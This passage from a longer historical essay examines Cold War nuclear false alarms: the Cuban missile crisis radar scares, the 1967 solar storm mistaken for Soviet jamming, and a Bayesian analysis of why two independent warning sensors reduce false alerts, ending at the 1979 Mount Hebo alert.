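The defence is fairly convincing for the bombers. Nothing in Fryklund's account suggests that Power was about to order an attack, and aircraft did have the two hours. The same argument would not have covered a decision to launch missiles. The alarm also tested only the first of the checks, since the bombers never left the ground, so the claim that the others would have worked is a prediction.

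The prediction also assumes that the checks were independent. The Pentagon's BMEWS displays, like SAC's, received their data from NORAD in Colorado, so the same fault might have affected some of the screens that leaders in Washington would have checked for other signs of an attack.

Chiles lists the blackout among the five most chilling Cold War alerts. *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, *Command and Control*, argues more generally that each extra precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators a false sense of confidence. The review gives the example of an Air Force crew that flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles out of Minot, North Dakota, in August 2007, believing they were conventional. Nobody had checked the missiles properly because everyone assumed someone else would.

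SAC's back-up lines made a complete breakdown less likely, but much more frightening when it happened in November 1961. The officers took the silence seriously because they wrongly believed that so many lines could not all fail together. If SAC had depended on a single unreliable line, its failure would have been a nuisance, and the officers would probably have called the telephone company.

SAC needed to know where its lines actually ran, including the stretches that belonged to the telephone company. Having fewer lines would have left it cut off more often.

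## What did radars and alert forces misread during the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The BMEWS radars all faced north, and nobody was watching for a missile from the south. The Air Force improvised a radar watch within days. In the first week, its crews reported a simulated missile as a real one, mistook a satellite for two missiles and were alarmed by an American test launch.

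NORAD already knew that missiles might come from other directions. Its history of the second half of 1963 records that early in 1962 the command had asked for a system to detect sea-launched missiles, but no such system was in place when the crisis began.

A false report of a missile launch from Cuba was especially dangerous because President Kennedy had promised on 22 October to treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Realtime1960s' *Air Force Missile Crews Went on Maximum Alert During Cuban Crisis*, a news report from that November, quotes the speech. SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October.

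### Three radars turned south

The Air Force called the new watch Falling Leaves. Most of what is known about it comes from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, which Kelly's *Operation Falling Leaves* (2012) quotes at length. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history written soon afterwards by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, covers only the Alabama radar.

| Radar | Usual job | On watch from | Known problems |
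|---|---|---|---|
| Moorestown, New Jersey | Prototype of Thule's tracking radar | 24 October | No second radar to check it for four days |
| Laredo, Texas | Tracking objects in space | Night of 28–29 October | Missing spare parts and instructions, poorly trained crews, no quick way to test the equipment |
| Thomasville, Alabama | Detecting aircraft | Before dawn on 30 October | Out of action more than 16 per cent of the time |

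Between 27 and 29 October, technicians at Thomasville installed missile-detection equipment taken from radar stations in Pennsylvania and Virginia. Laredo's display equipment came from an island base in Alaska without its maintenance instructions.

The sites had hotlines to NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Thomasville's ran from the missile scope to the BMEWS display centre in Colorado Springs and stayed open all the time. A classified written message took over two hours to travel between Thomasville and Air Defense Command's headquarters, and the crews expected five minutes or less between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States, so they had to report by voice. A spoken report gives headquarters the crew's conclusion without the measurements behind it.

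### A test launch from Florida

The Pentagon had considered how American test launches might look from Cuba. Debris from a Thor rocket had fallen on the island in November 1960, reportedly killing a cow. During the crisis, officials postponed every launch that would cross Cuba, including a Thor due on 24 October. Other launches from Florida continued, but nobody had arranged to tell the Falling Leaves crews about them.

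On the afternoon of 26 October the Air Force fired a Titan II ICBM from Florida towards the South Atlantic. The radar crew at Moorestown saw the missile on their screens and later told Sagan they had been shocked. They took a few minutes to establish that it was flying south-east and would not land in the United States.

An Air Defense Command colonel then flew to Florida to explain the problem to the people launching the missiles. By the next day the test range had changed its rules to give the radar crews advance notice of launches, and Sagan found no further alarms of this kind.

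Sagan counts it as good news that Moorestown could tell a departing missile from an attacking one without a second radar. But this took a few minutes, and the crew expected to have only five minutes in a real attack.

### The missile heading for Tampa

On the morning of Sunday 28 October, Moorestown reported an attack. This account follows the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of mishaps, which uses Sagan's version wherever its sources disagree.

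Shortly before 9 a.m., the crew were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon and produced a real echo. The crew confused the two and told NORAD by voice that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

NORAD alerted its forces but had no other radar to consult, because Laredo and Thomasville were not yet on watch. Moorestown had also stopped receiving its usual notice of passing satellites because the centre that supplied it had other work during the crisis. There was no explosion at 9:02, and the crew then worked out what had happened and told NORAD.

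Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* gives the same impact time and cause, and Chiles mentions the alarm in one line. Neither adds independent evidence, so the evidence for the detailed sequence comes from Sagan, who worked from logbooks, unit histories and interviews.

Moscow radio began broadcasting Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles at 9 a.m. Washington time. If that time and the time given for the alarm are both right, NORAD was waiting for an explosion in Florida as the crisis was ending.

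One reason to run a test tape on a live warning radar is that a test is most useful when it involves the equipment and people that would have to handle a real attack. Moorestown was also the only radar watching Cuba, which suggests that it could not easily go off the air for a test. If so, the lack of a second radar helped to cause the alarm as well as making it harder to dismiss.

Asking the Moorestown crew whether their radar was really detecting anything would not have exposed the false alarm, because the satellite was there and they could truthfully have said yes. The same question would have exposed the Soviet training data of January 1978.

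A better safeguard is to give simulated data a label that stays with it, and to warn headquarters before a test begins. But a label on a tape is of little use if an operator reports a missile by telephone. NORAD had not solved the problem by 1979, when simulated data caused another alarm. Afterwards, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, though he expected "human safeguards" to contain them.

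There was also a reason to doubt the Tampa report itself. Tampa is about 600 kilometres from the Cuban missile sites, and a missile flying that distance on the path that needs the least energy rises to about a quarter of it:

600 km ÷ 4 = 150 km

Moorestown was about 1,800 kilometres from the middle of that path. At that distance, the curve of the Earth hides everything below an altitude of roughly 200 kilometres. The radar could have detected a missile bound for Washington, which would climb much higher, but it would probably have missed one bound for Tampa unless the missile took an unusually steep path.

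Thomasville was only about half as far away, and its horizon over the Straits of Florida was low enough to bring such a missile into view. One of its veterans complains in a comment on Kelly's page that Moorestown always got the credit for watching Cuba, and the geometry partly supports his complaint. No one at NORAD seems to have raised this objection on the morning of the alarm, but that would have been a lot to expect in a few minutes.

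### Waiting for the flash

NORAD could check for a nuclear explosion with the Bomb Alarm System, which was supposed to report the time and place of any such explosion automatically. Western Union, the telegraph company, built the system for the Air Force, and it had been in service for only eight weeks. According to NORAD's history of the second half of 1962, it covered 98 places in the continental United States and the radar sites at Thule and Clear.

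Western Union mounted the optical sensors on poles several miles from each likely target, usually three to a target. The equipment also checked its own lines, so the display could distinguish a dead sensor from a detonation. In 1961, SAC's officers had been unable to tell whether a detonation had caused their telephone lines to go dead.

This was a good check on Moorestown because neither a satellite nor a test tape would produce a flash over Florida. The predicted impact point was on the coast near Clearwater, close enough to the air base at Tampa that the sensors at the base would very probably have detected the explosion of a large warhead.

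But the system could confirm an attack only after a weapon had exploded. NORAD could wait until 9:02 because Moorestown had reported only one missile, and a single explosion near Tampa would have left almost all of SAC's bombers and missiles intact. If the tape had simulated thirty missiles heading for bomber bases, waiting for an explosion would have risked the aircraft the warning was meant to save.

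The Bomb Alarm System could also give false alarms. During the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, it reported nuclear explosions in Arizona and South Carolina, according to Chiles. A similar error on 28 October 1962 might have seemed to confirm the reported attack on Tampa. The Air Force was already planning a successor that would also use seismic and electromagnetic sensors, starting with four sites around Washington in 1963.

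### Two more objects in orbit

Later the same day, the Laredo radar crew reported two possible missiles over Georgia, at 5:26 p.m. according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The crew was tracking a satellite. Sagan says the radar became operational that night, so the crew may still have been setting it up at 5:26, or the sources may be using different time zones.

NORAD thought the call had come from Moorestown, a more capable radar, so it took the call more seriously. Moorestown's crew did not correct the mistake. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the report, nobody had noticed an impact, and headquarters put little faith in the warning. This account also depends on Sagan.

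A second radar was meant to help NORAD reject false reports, but it produced one on its first day. The second radar could have been a useful check only if NORAD had known which radar the report came from and had requested the other's measurements.

Laredo's mistake is a little surprising, since the radar normally tracked objects in space. Thule and Clear had needed a modification in 1961 to stop satellites from causing alarms, but a hastily converted radar did not automatically get the same protection. Similar errors continued in newer systems. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records that on 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and senior officers held a conference call to assess it.

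The evidence for another alarm, on 24 October, is much weaker. A Soviet Mars probe broke up in Earth orbit that day. In 1968 Bernard Lovell, the astronomer who ran the Jodrell Bank observatory in England, wrote that the explosion had led the United States to believe a massive ICBM attack was under way.

The break-up certainly happened, and American tracking stations received notice of the debris on 31 October. The claim about an attack warning rests on Lovell, who had no position in the American warning system. NORAD's command-post logs for those dates were still classified when the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list appeared. A cloud of new objects may well have startled some BMEWS operators. NORAD as a whole is less likely to have thought a massive attack had begun, since fragments in orbit have no impact points and this would have been the most serious alarm of the crisis.

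### A bear, a klaxon and a lost aircraft

On 22 October the Air Defense Command sent 161 fighters to 16 lesser airfields so that an attack could not destroy them all on their home bases. (An article by NORAD's command historian in Perspectives on History (2014) gives the figures as 155 fighters and 20 airfields.) The fighters carried nuclear weapons for use against bombers. The command had never before ordered a flight with such weapons on board.

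Late on the evening of 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence. The intruder was "probably a bear", according to McMullen and colleagues, but the guard set off a sabotage alert across the region.

In the usual account, which comes from Sagan, the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so the sabotage alert set off the klaxon for nuclear-armed F-106 fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at DEFCON 3, so they thought war had begun. They were already starting down the runway when someone drove out from the command post and signalled them to stop.

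McMullen and colleagues place a similar incident at Duluth. In their account, the 11th Fighter-Interceptor Squadron could not identify the klaxon and began launching its alert aircraft as a precaution. Commanders recalled the fighters before take-off, and the base later changed its klaxon system.

Both incidents may have happened, since the alert spread to many bases. Accounts may also have placed a single incident at two bases, because the same squadron had moved some of its aircraft to Volk on 23 October. Volk had only limited navigation equipment, and the Air Force was still looking for enough control-tower operators to staff it around the clock. This makes it more believable that someone had to stop the fighters by car, but Sagan is the only source for the faulty wiring there.

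In August, inspectors had found that the Duluth squadron needed 19 minutes to get all its pilots into their seats. During the crisis, it had to be ready to take off in five. The faster response would have been valuable in a real attack, but it left much less time to discover that the suspected saboteur was a bear.

On 27 October, a U-2 really did cross the Soviet border. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, was flying from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over north-eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s to protect him. Sagan found that the F-102s were carrying nuclear missiles because of the alert.

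Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that an intruding American plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. The Soviet air defences had detected the aircraft correctly but could not determine from radar why it was there.

### Did the crisis make people more credulous?

The crisis seems to have made guards and pilots quicker to act. McMullen and colleagues mention several groundless sabotage alerts in the region around Duluth. A Thomasville veteran remembers a guard firing at a mule in a cornfield because it would not halt. The squadron that failed to recognise its klaxon treated it as an order to take off. The pilots might ordinarily have suspected a drill, but drills had been banned.

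The Moorestown crew reported an attack even though the test they were running offered a harmless explanation. Expecting a missile from Cuba may have made them readier to see one. But they were working alone, with no satellite predictions and only minutes to decide, so their mistake is weak evidence that they were too easily convinced.

NORAD's headquarters appears to have been more careful. It took no irreversible step after either report on 28 October and gave the second little weight. Its rules also required fighters to try to divert a Cuban or Soviet aircraft before attacking it, according to Perspectives on History. The quick change to the test-launch rules also suggests that officers were trying to prevent mistakes.

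Some of this apparent restraint may just reflect a lack of time. Moorestown's report reached NORAD only minutes before the predicted impact, so the alarm was largely over before anyone could have done much. If the predicted impact had been half an hour away, NORAD and SAC would have had more time to check the report, but also to launch bombers.

It would have been reasonable to take alarms more seriously during the crisis, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the chance of an attack rose from 1 in 100 per year to 1 in 100 per day, and the radars would detect four attacks out of five. In a week they would give, on average:

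7 × 1/100 × 0.8 = 0.056 genuine alarms

The improvised radars would also give about three false alarms a week, if the first week of Falling Leaves was typical and the Titan scare counts as an alarm. About one alarm in 55 would then be genuine, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the peacetime example, which has the same chance of detection and one false alarm a year. The risk of attack is 365 times higher than in that example, but an alarm is only a little more than twice as likely to be real because the improvised radars produce so many more false ones.

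Sagan found that the official reports recorded no serious false warnings, although logbooks and other records showed at least three incidents. The reports even recommended setting up Falling Leaves again in another crisis. NORAD's half-yearly history devoted six of its 88 pages to the crisis.

There may have been more than three false alarms. A former Thomasville radar operator writes in a comment on Kelly's page that his crew also had a false launch report, which "was quickly recognized as false". No other source mentions it. Alarms that crews dismissed within seconds were less likely to leave a record than those that reached headquarters, so the recorded cases probably make the operators look more credulous than they were.

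## How did a solar storm come to be taken for Soviet jamming in May 1967?

On 23 May 1967, radio noise from the sun disrupted the BMEWS radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, and American commanders suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them. SAC prepared some of its bombers for takeoff. NORAD's solar forecasters then explained that the sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground.

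The fullest account is by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*. Several of them are retired officers of the Air Weather Service, the Air Force branch that employed the forecasters. The paper has strong evidence about the sun, because observatories measured it throughout the day, but much less about what SAC did.

### The bursts and the storm

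A large group of sunspots came into view around 17 May and gave off a strong radio burst on 21 May. According to Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, the duty forecaster, Lee Snyder, said at a briefing on the morning of the 23rd that the group might interfere with communications. Three flares followed. The times below are in Universal Time, seven hours ahead of standard time in Colorado.

| Time | Event | Effect |
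|---|---|---|
| 23 May, 18:17 | First flare peaks in X-rays | Small radio burst |
| 23 May, 18:46 | Second flare, the strongest in X-rays | Shortwave radio fades on the sunlit side of the Earth |
| 23 May, 19:53 | Third flare, with the strongest radio burst | BMEWS disrupted, by Knipp's account |
| 23 May, 23:30 | Fast protons reach the Arctic | Shortwave radio fails near the pole |
| 25 May, 10:21 | First shock wave from the flares arrives | Geomagnetic storm begins |

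Shortwave radio works over long distances because signals bounce off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layers of the atmosphere. X-rays from a flare add charge to the lowest layers, which then absorb the signals. SAC's main radio system for reaching its aircraft used these frequencies, so SAC had trouble talking to its bombers before the radars failed. Knipp told CBS News in *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert* that things were "already kind of edgy" when the third burst disrupted BMEWS.

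Pratt gives the events in a slightly different order, with the radars failing at about noon Colorado time, before the largest burst. Neither version cites a log from the radar sites, so the exact time is uncertain.

The geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, was a separate event. The flares' X-rays and radio waves reached the Earth in about eight minutes, but the clouds of charged particles took about 40 hours. Air Force Space Command's *Space Environmental Impacts on DoD Operations* (1997), a guide for military operators, gives a normal delay of 24 to 72 hours. The storm of 25–26 May was the eighth largest on record by one standard index, and people saw the northern lights in New Mexico, but it came too late to affect the radars on the 23rd. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* must therefore be wrong to blame charged particles and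 geomagnetic disturbances for the interference.

### How the sun blinds a radar

A radar detects very faint echoes, which radio noise in the same band can mask. BMEWS worked at 440 megahertz (MHz), where the sun always emits some noise. Astronomers measure this noise in solar flux units, each equal to 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz. During the third burst, an observatory in Massachusetts recorded 373,000 units at 606 MHz, the highest figure anyone had reported until then.

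For comparison, Marqué, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation*, put the quiet sun at 75 units at 1,060 MHz:

373,000 ÷ 75 ≈ 5,000

This ratio is rough because the two frequencies differ. The quiet sun is fainter at lower frequencies, so the burst was probably more than 5,000 times as strong as normal.

Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 MHz, the BMEWS frequency, but Knipp and colleagues consider it "virtually certain" that the noise was extremely high there too. Solar bursts can be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. Marqué and colleagues describe one in November 2015 that reached about 157,000 units at 1,060 MHz but only about 1,000 at 610 MHz. The inference is safer for 1967 because that burst was strong both above and below 440 MHz, and went off the scale at 184 MHz.

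### Where was the sun?

Knipp and colleagues write that some of the fixed BMEWS antennas pointed directly at the setting sun, but this doesn't fit the time of day. At 19:53 the sun was about 29 degrees above the horizon at Thule and 42 degrees above it at Clear, where it was mid-morning. The search antennas at both sites pointed much lower, near the horizon. The sun was low only at Fylingdales, about 2 degrees up in the north-west.

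The noise at Thule and Clear therefore probably entered from outside the antennas' main beams. Every antenna has some sensitivity in other directions, called side lobes and back lobes. Knipp and colleagues also mention this route, and the sun's position suggests it was the main one.

A rough calculation shows it could have been enough. If half the area of one of Thule's huge antennas collected signals usefully and the receivers were typical of the period, the quiet sun in the middle of the beam would have been roughly 1,000 times as strong as a receiver's own noise. The table gives the sun's noise as a multiple of the receiver's, assuming the antenna was 10,000 times less sensitive to signals from the side.

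| | Sun in the main beam | Sun off to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet sun | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Burst of 23 May | 5,000,000 | 500 |

On an ordinary day, the sun would blind the radar only in the narrow strip of sky around it, and only when it was low. Anywhere else it would add a tenth to the noise, which the crew would hardly notice. During the burst, the noise from the side alone would be 500 times the receiver's own, whichever way the antenna faced. By the same fourth-power rule as for the moon's echo, the radar's range would shrink by the fourth root of 500, or about 4.7:

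4,630 km ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1,000 km

At that range, Thule's radar could not have reached Soviet territory. The side-lobe figure is a guess, and a better-shielded antenna would have lost less range. But a burst of this size could plausibly have disabled the whole site even with the sun well outside the beams.

Solar noise can also create false targets. In 2015, air traffic radars in Belgium, Sweden and Norway displayed lines of non-existent aircraft in the direction of the sun, and Sweden partly closed its airspace. These radars rely on replies from equipment on board aircraft, so they are not a close match for BMEWS. Knipp and colleagues quote an Air Force history that describes a closer parallel. During a solar flare in July 2002, a NORAD radar site reported "multiple inbounds", meaning several objects apparently approaching. None of the accounts of 1967 mentions false missile tracks, which would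 have made the forecasters' job harder.

### Why it looked like jamming

Jamming means transmitting noise at a radar's frequency to hide something from it, and a burst of radio noise from the sun has much the same effect on a receiver. Military radar operators had made the same mistake during the Second World War, when they reported enemy jamming that turned out to come from the sun.

According to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), the United States regarded any attack on the BMEWS stations, including jamming, as an act of war. An enemy might well blind the stations just before launching missiles. The Six-Day War in the Middle East was also only two weeks away.

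All three BMEWS sites were disrupted at once, although they were roughly 3,000 kilometres or more apart, so an ordinary fault seemed unlikely. Vehicles and test equipment had disturbed BMEWS before, but that noise was confined to a single site. As in November 1961, when one relay station silenced several lines, officers had to decide what could affect all of them together. A coordinated Soviet operation could, and so could the sun if it was above the horizon at every site.

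The storm was nearly not mistaken for jamming, because the solar burst could reach only stations where the sun was up. The sun set at Fylingdales about 20 minutes after the third flare peaked. In December, Thule would have been in polar night, so the same burst could have reached only some of the stations.

This gave NORAD a way to test the solar explanation. If a site in darkness had reported the same noise, the sun could not have been responsible. NORAD checked and learned that all three sites were in daylight. Snyder also recalls that the "jamming" faded as the sun's radio emissions faded. A Soviet jammer would have had no reason to follow the sun's output. This second test was stronger but took longer, because someone had to wait for the burst to weaken.

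A steerable antenna might have allowed a third test, in which the crew turned it to find where the noise was loudest. At Thule, that direction would have been south-west, an odd place for a Soviet jammer. No account records whether anyone tried this.

### The forecasters in the mountain

The Air Weather Service had begun to study the sun after Sputnik, when it sent three weather officers to take advanced degrees in the subject. The service's solar network was partly meant to support NORAD's radars, some of which had already suffered interference from the sun and the northern lights. The network made trial predictions from late 1962 and regular ones from the second half of 1964.

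Its Solar Forecast Center opened in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. It soon moved into Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado, and began working around the clock. The first forecasting manual appeared in April 1966. By May 1967 the centre was issuing four forecasts a day, using reports sent by telephone and teletype from four observatories in the United States and others in Greece and the Philippines.

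During the burst, NORAD's command post asked whether anything was happening on the sun. An ordinary weather forecaster passed the question to Snyder, who remembers replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away", before giving the details more calmly.

*USAF Space Weather Support* (1995), a conference paper by P. J. Citrone that Knipp and colleagues quote, states that the Air Weather Service told NORAD what was happening in real time, but that outside agencies did not know and "made uninformed decisions". The passage doesn't name the agencies, but SAC was presumably one of them.

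The layout of the warning system probably contributed. SAC saw BMEWS data as soon as NORAD did, but the solar forecasters were at NORAD, and their explanation had to reach SAC by voice. SAC could therefore learn that something was wrong with the radars before it heard why. Direct access to the data was meant to save SAC time, but in this case it may also have let SAC react too early.

Explaining the noise could not restore the radars, and NORAD would have had difficulty detecting a real attack while it lasted. But accepting the forecasters' explanation added little risk, because nobody could time an attack to coincide with a flare. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 per year, as in the earlier examples, the chance that one begins in a particular hour is about 1 in 900,000.

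### How near was war?

The American Geophysical Union, which published the paper, announced it with a headline about the "brink of war" and wrote that the United States had avoided a potential nuclear exchange. Astronomy went further in *May 23, 1967*, claiming that the military interpreted the interference as "an incoming Soviet attack". That is an overstatement, since apparent jamming could only suggest that an attack might follow.

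Al Buckles, SAC's emergency action controller that day, gives a much calmer account. He told National Geographic that he and senior SAC officers conferred by telephone with NORAD and the Pentagon and concluded after about ten minutes that the cause was natural. They did not call the president. Pratt writes that commanders were confident of the solar explanation within an hour. Both accounts could be true if SAC reached its conclusion quickly and the forces took longer to return to normal.

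SAC could not wait an hour for an explanation before getting its bomber crews into their aircraft. It might have waited ten minutes, though even that would have used up most of the warning time.

Evidence about the bombers is thin. Knipp and colleagues say the bombers were "positioned" to take off, and credit the forecasters with allowing the engines to cool. They rely partly on the memories of people involved and on online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, the forecasters' commander, who died in late 2015. Pratt reports that no detailed accounts survive from the individual bases, though some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway. SAC rehearsed that step only rarely. The passage from Citrone's paper, which goes back to Air Force documents of the early 1980s, calls the event a "near incident" and doesn't mention bombers.

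So some crews probably did prepare for take-off, although the evidence depends heavily on what people recalled nearly fifty years later. There is no sign that anyone proposed an attack, either then or in November 1961, when SAC's whole alert force went to the runways.

Knipp and colleagues argue that a mass take-off would have been especially dangerous because the storm was blocking radio communication and, they say, SAC crews were trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. This contradicts the "Fail Safe" procedure of 1958, under which bombers turned back unless ordered to continue. If that procedure still applied in 1967, the bombers would have turned back during a radio blackout. A launch could still have alarmed Soviet leaders, especially during a crisis in the Middle East.

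Knipp was more cautious than the headlines. She told CBS News that reports from NORAD and SAC were apparently crossing at the Pentagon on their way to the president, and that she didn't know whether he had to approve the launch of additional aircraft. She could not say whether the country had been on the verge of something or "cooler heads" had prevailed all along. Buckles's account supports the second possibility, but he could speak only for the conference he took part in.

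### What changed afterwards

The Air Force expanded its solar forecasting quickly. Within months it had a section for the ionosphere, and in late 1968 it announced a plan to combine its monitoring efforts into one Space Environment Support System. By 1969 it had solar observers in Tehran, Athens and Manila and at four American sites. In 1973 the forecasting centre moved to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, mainly for its computers, which also put the forecasters on the same base as SAC's headquarters. Knipp heard from a Russian-born colleague that Soviet spending on solar research also rose sharply, though this is second-hand.

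Forecasters can say that a sunspot group is likely to produce flares, as Snyder did that morning, but Marqué and colleagues write that there is still no way to predict the kind of radio burst that disrupts radars. Forecasters can explain the noise within minutes of its arrival, but only if someone is measuring the sun at or near the radar's frequency. The Air Force's radio observatories now monitor 410 MHz, close to the old BMEWS band. In November 2015 they had no channel near 1,000 MHz, so the burst that disrupted Sweden's air traffic looked unremarkable on their instruments.

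## How does a second kind of sensor stop a false alarm, and when does it fail?

In May 1967 NORAD's solar forecasters could explain why the radars couldn't detect missiles, but NORAD had no satellites to detect launches in the meantime. A few years later it had them, and warning officers could compare satellite and radar data.

Dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor, using different physics, to detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the American system, describe the sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the infrared radiation, or heat, from a missile's burning motor, and minutes later ground radars detect the missile itself.

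Few natural events imitate both a missile's flame and its radar echo. The rising moon returns a radar echo but produces no flame. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a flame, but no object then rises above the radar's horizon. The two sensors' reports also have to match in time and place, because a missile launched from a given spot can reach the radar's beams only within a certain few minutes.

The United States gained this ability in the early 1970s. By the end of the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, it was preparing to deploy the infrared satellites of its Defense Support Program, and in 1972 NORAD began linking its warning systems into one network. The Air Force already had over-the-horizon radars, which could detect a launch within five to seven minutes. But these also depended on radio signals, so a solar flare could probably have disrupted them along with BMEWS.

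Before the satellites flew, analysts were working on how to combine the reports. Turner (1969) examined ways to correlate several warning systems and calculated false-warning rates and warning times in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses.

### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way once an alarm has sounded. Take the chance that an attack happens and sets off the alarm, then divide it by the chance that the alarm sounds for any reason at all. In symbols, with A for an attack, S for an alarm and a vertical bar for "given":

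P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

Take the invented radar from the first section, which detects four attacks in five and gives one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 per year, the chance that one begins in a particular hour is about 1 in 876,000. The chance of a false alarm in that hour is 1 in 8,760. Multiplying everything by 876,000 makes the numbers easier to read:

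P(A | S) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.008

Now add an infrared satellite with the same detection rate and the same number of false alarms. If the two sensors fail independently, they both detect an attack with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They both give a false alarm in the same hour with a chance of 1 in 8,760², or about 1 in 77 million. After the same multiplication:

P(A | both) = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.011) ≈ 0.98

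More than 99 per cent of the alarms from each of the two sensors are false, but when both sensors raise an alarm, it is real 98 per cent of the time.

Finally, suppose that once a century, on average, some event sets off both sensors together. Each sensor still gives only one false alarm a year, and 99 per cent of those still have nothing to do with the other sensor. But the shared event adds a whole false alarm per century to the bottom of the fraction:

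P(A | both) = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.011 + 1) ≈ 0.39

| Rule for believing an attack | Real attacks reported per century | False reports per century | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.64 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Two sensors with a rare shared cause | 0.64 | 1.01 | 39% |

Almost all the remaining false reports come from the shared cause, so improving either sensor would hardly help. SAC's duplicate telephone lines similarly went dead together in 1961 because they shared a relay point. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack from 20 to 36 per cent.

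The most obvious candidate for the shared cause is a real missile launch that isn't an attack. On the night of 14 March 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) says in a White House memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that such launches were not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, meaning the area where it might come down, took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A satellite and a radar could both have correctly confirmed this missile, so to dismiss the alarm, NORAD needed to know where it was heading.

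### Three kinds of conference

When a sensor reports something that might be a missile, American officers assess it in a series of telephone conferences. Hart and Goldwater describe three such conferences.

A missile display conference connects the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD's, SAC's, the Pentagon's and a reserve post in Maryland. It ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America. If he thinks there may be, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. No one had called one by October 1980, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) wrote in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that they knew of none since.

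Marsh (1985), a naval officer, gives NORAD's yearly counts in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
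| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

By 1983 the duty officers were holding about nine routine conferences a day and roughly five a week to evaluate a possible threat. A threat evaluation could be over in minutes, and the 999 held in the seven years through 1983 led to only six threat assessments.

The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. These reasons are plausible, and they mean the column can't be used to measure danger. Marsh criticises two earlier researchers, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm.

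The zeros after 1980 are also hard to interpret. Marsh explains that after NORAD changed its practice, its commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. An event that led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 might therefore not have led to one in 1983.

Hart and Goldwater attribute one of the four threat assessments in 1979 and 1980 to the Soviet training launch and another to a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. The other two came from faults downstream of the sensors. The first of these was the stray simulation data of 9 November 1979. The second was a faulty chip that, on 3 June 1980 and again three days later, put random 2s where messages to other command posts should have shown zero missiles. The sensors had detected no attack on any of these dates, and the Pentagon's duty officer called the June conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there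 was no threat.

In at least two of the six cases, the sensor site did have an indication of a launch, although Marsh writes that it had none in any of them. Soviet missiles were in flight in one case, in March 1980, and the Mount Hebo radar itself raised the alarm in another.

### Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and put him into a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a missile from a submarine. Odom (1979) described the call later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski. (The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.)

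NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". Odom found this chilling, and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left. Technically, he writes, the duty officer should have started another kind of conference, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and meanwhile the predicted time of impact passed.

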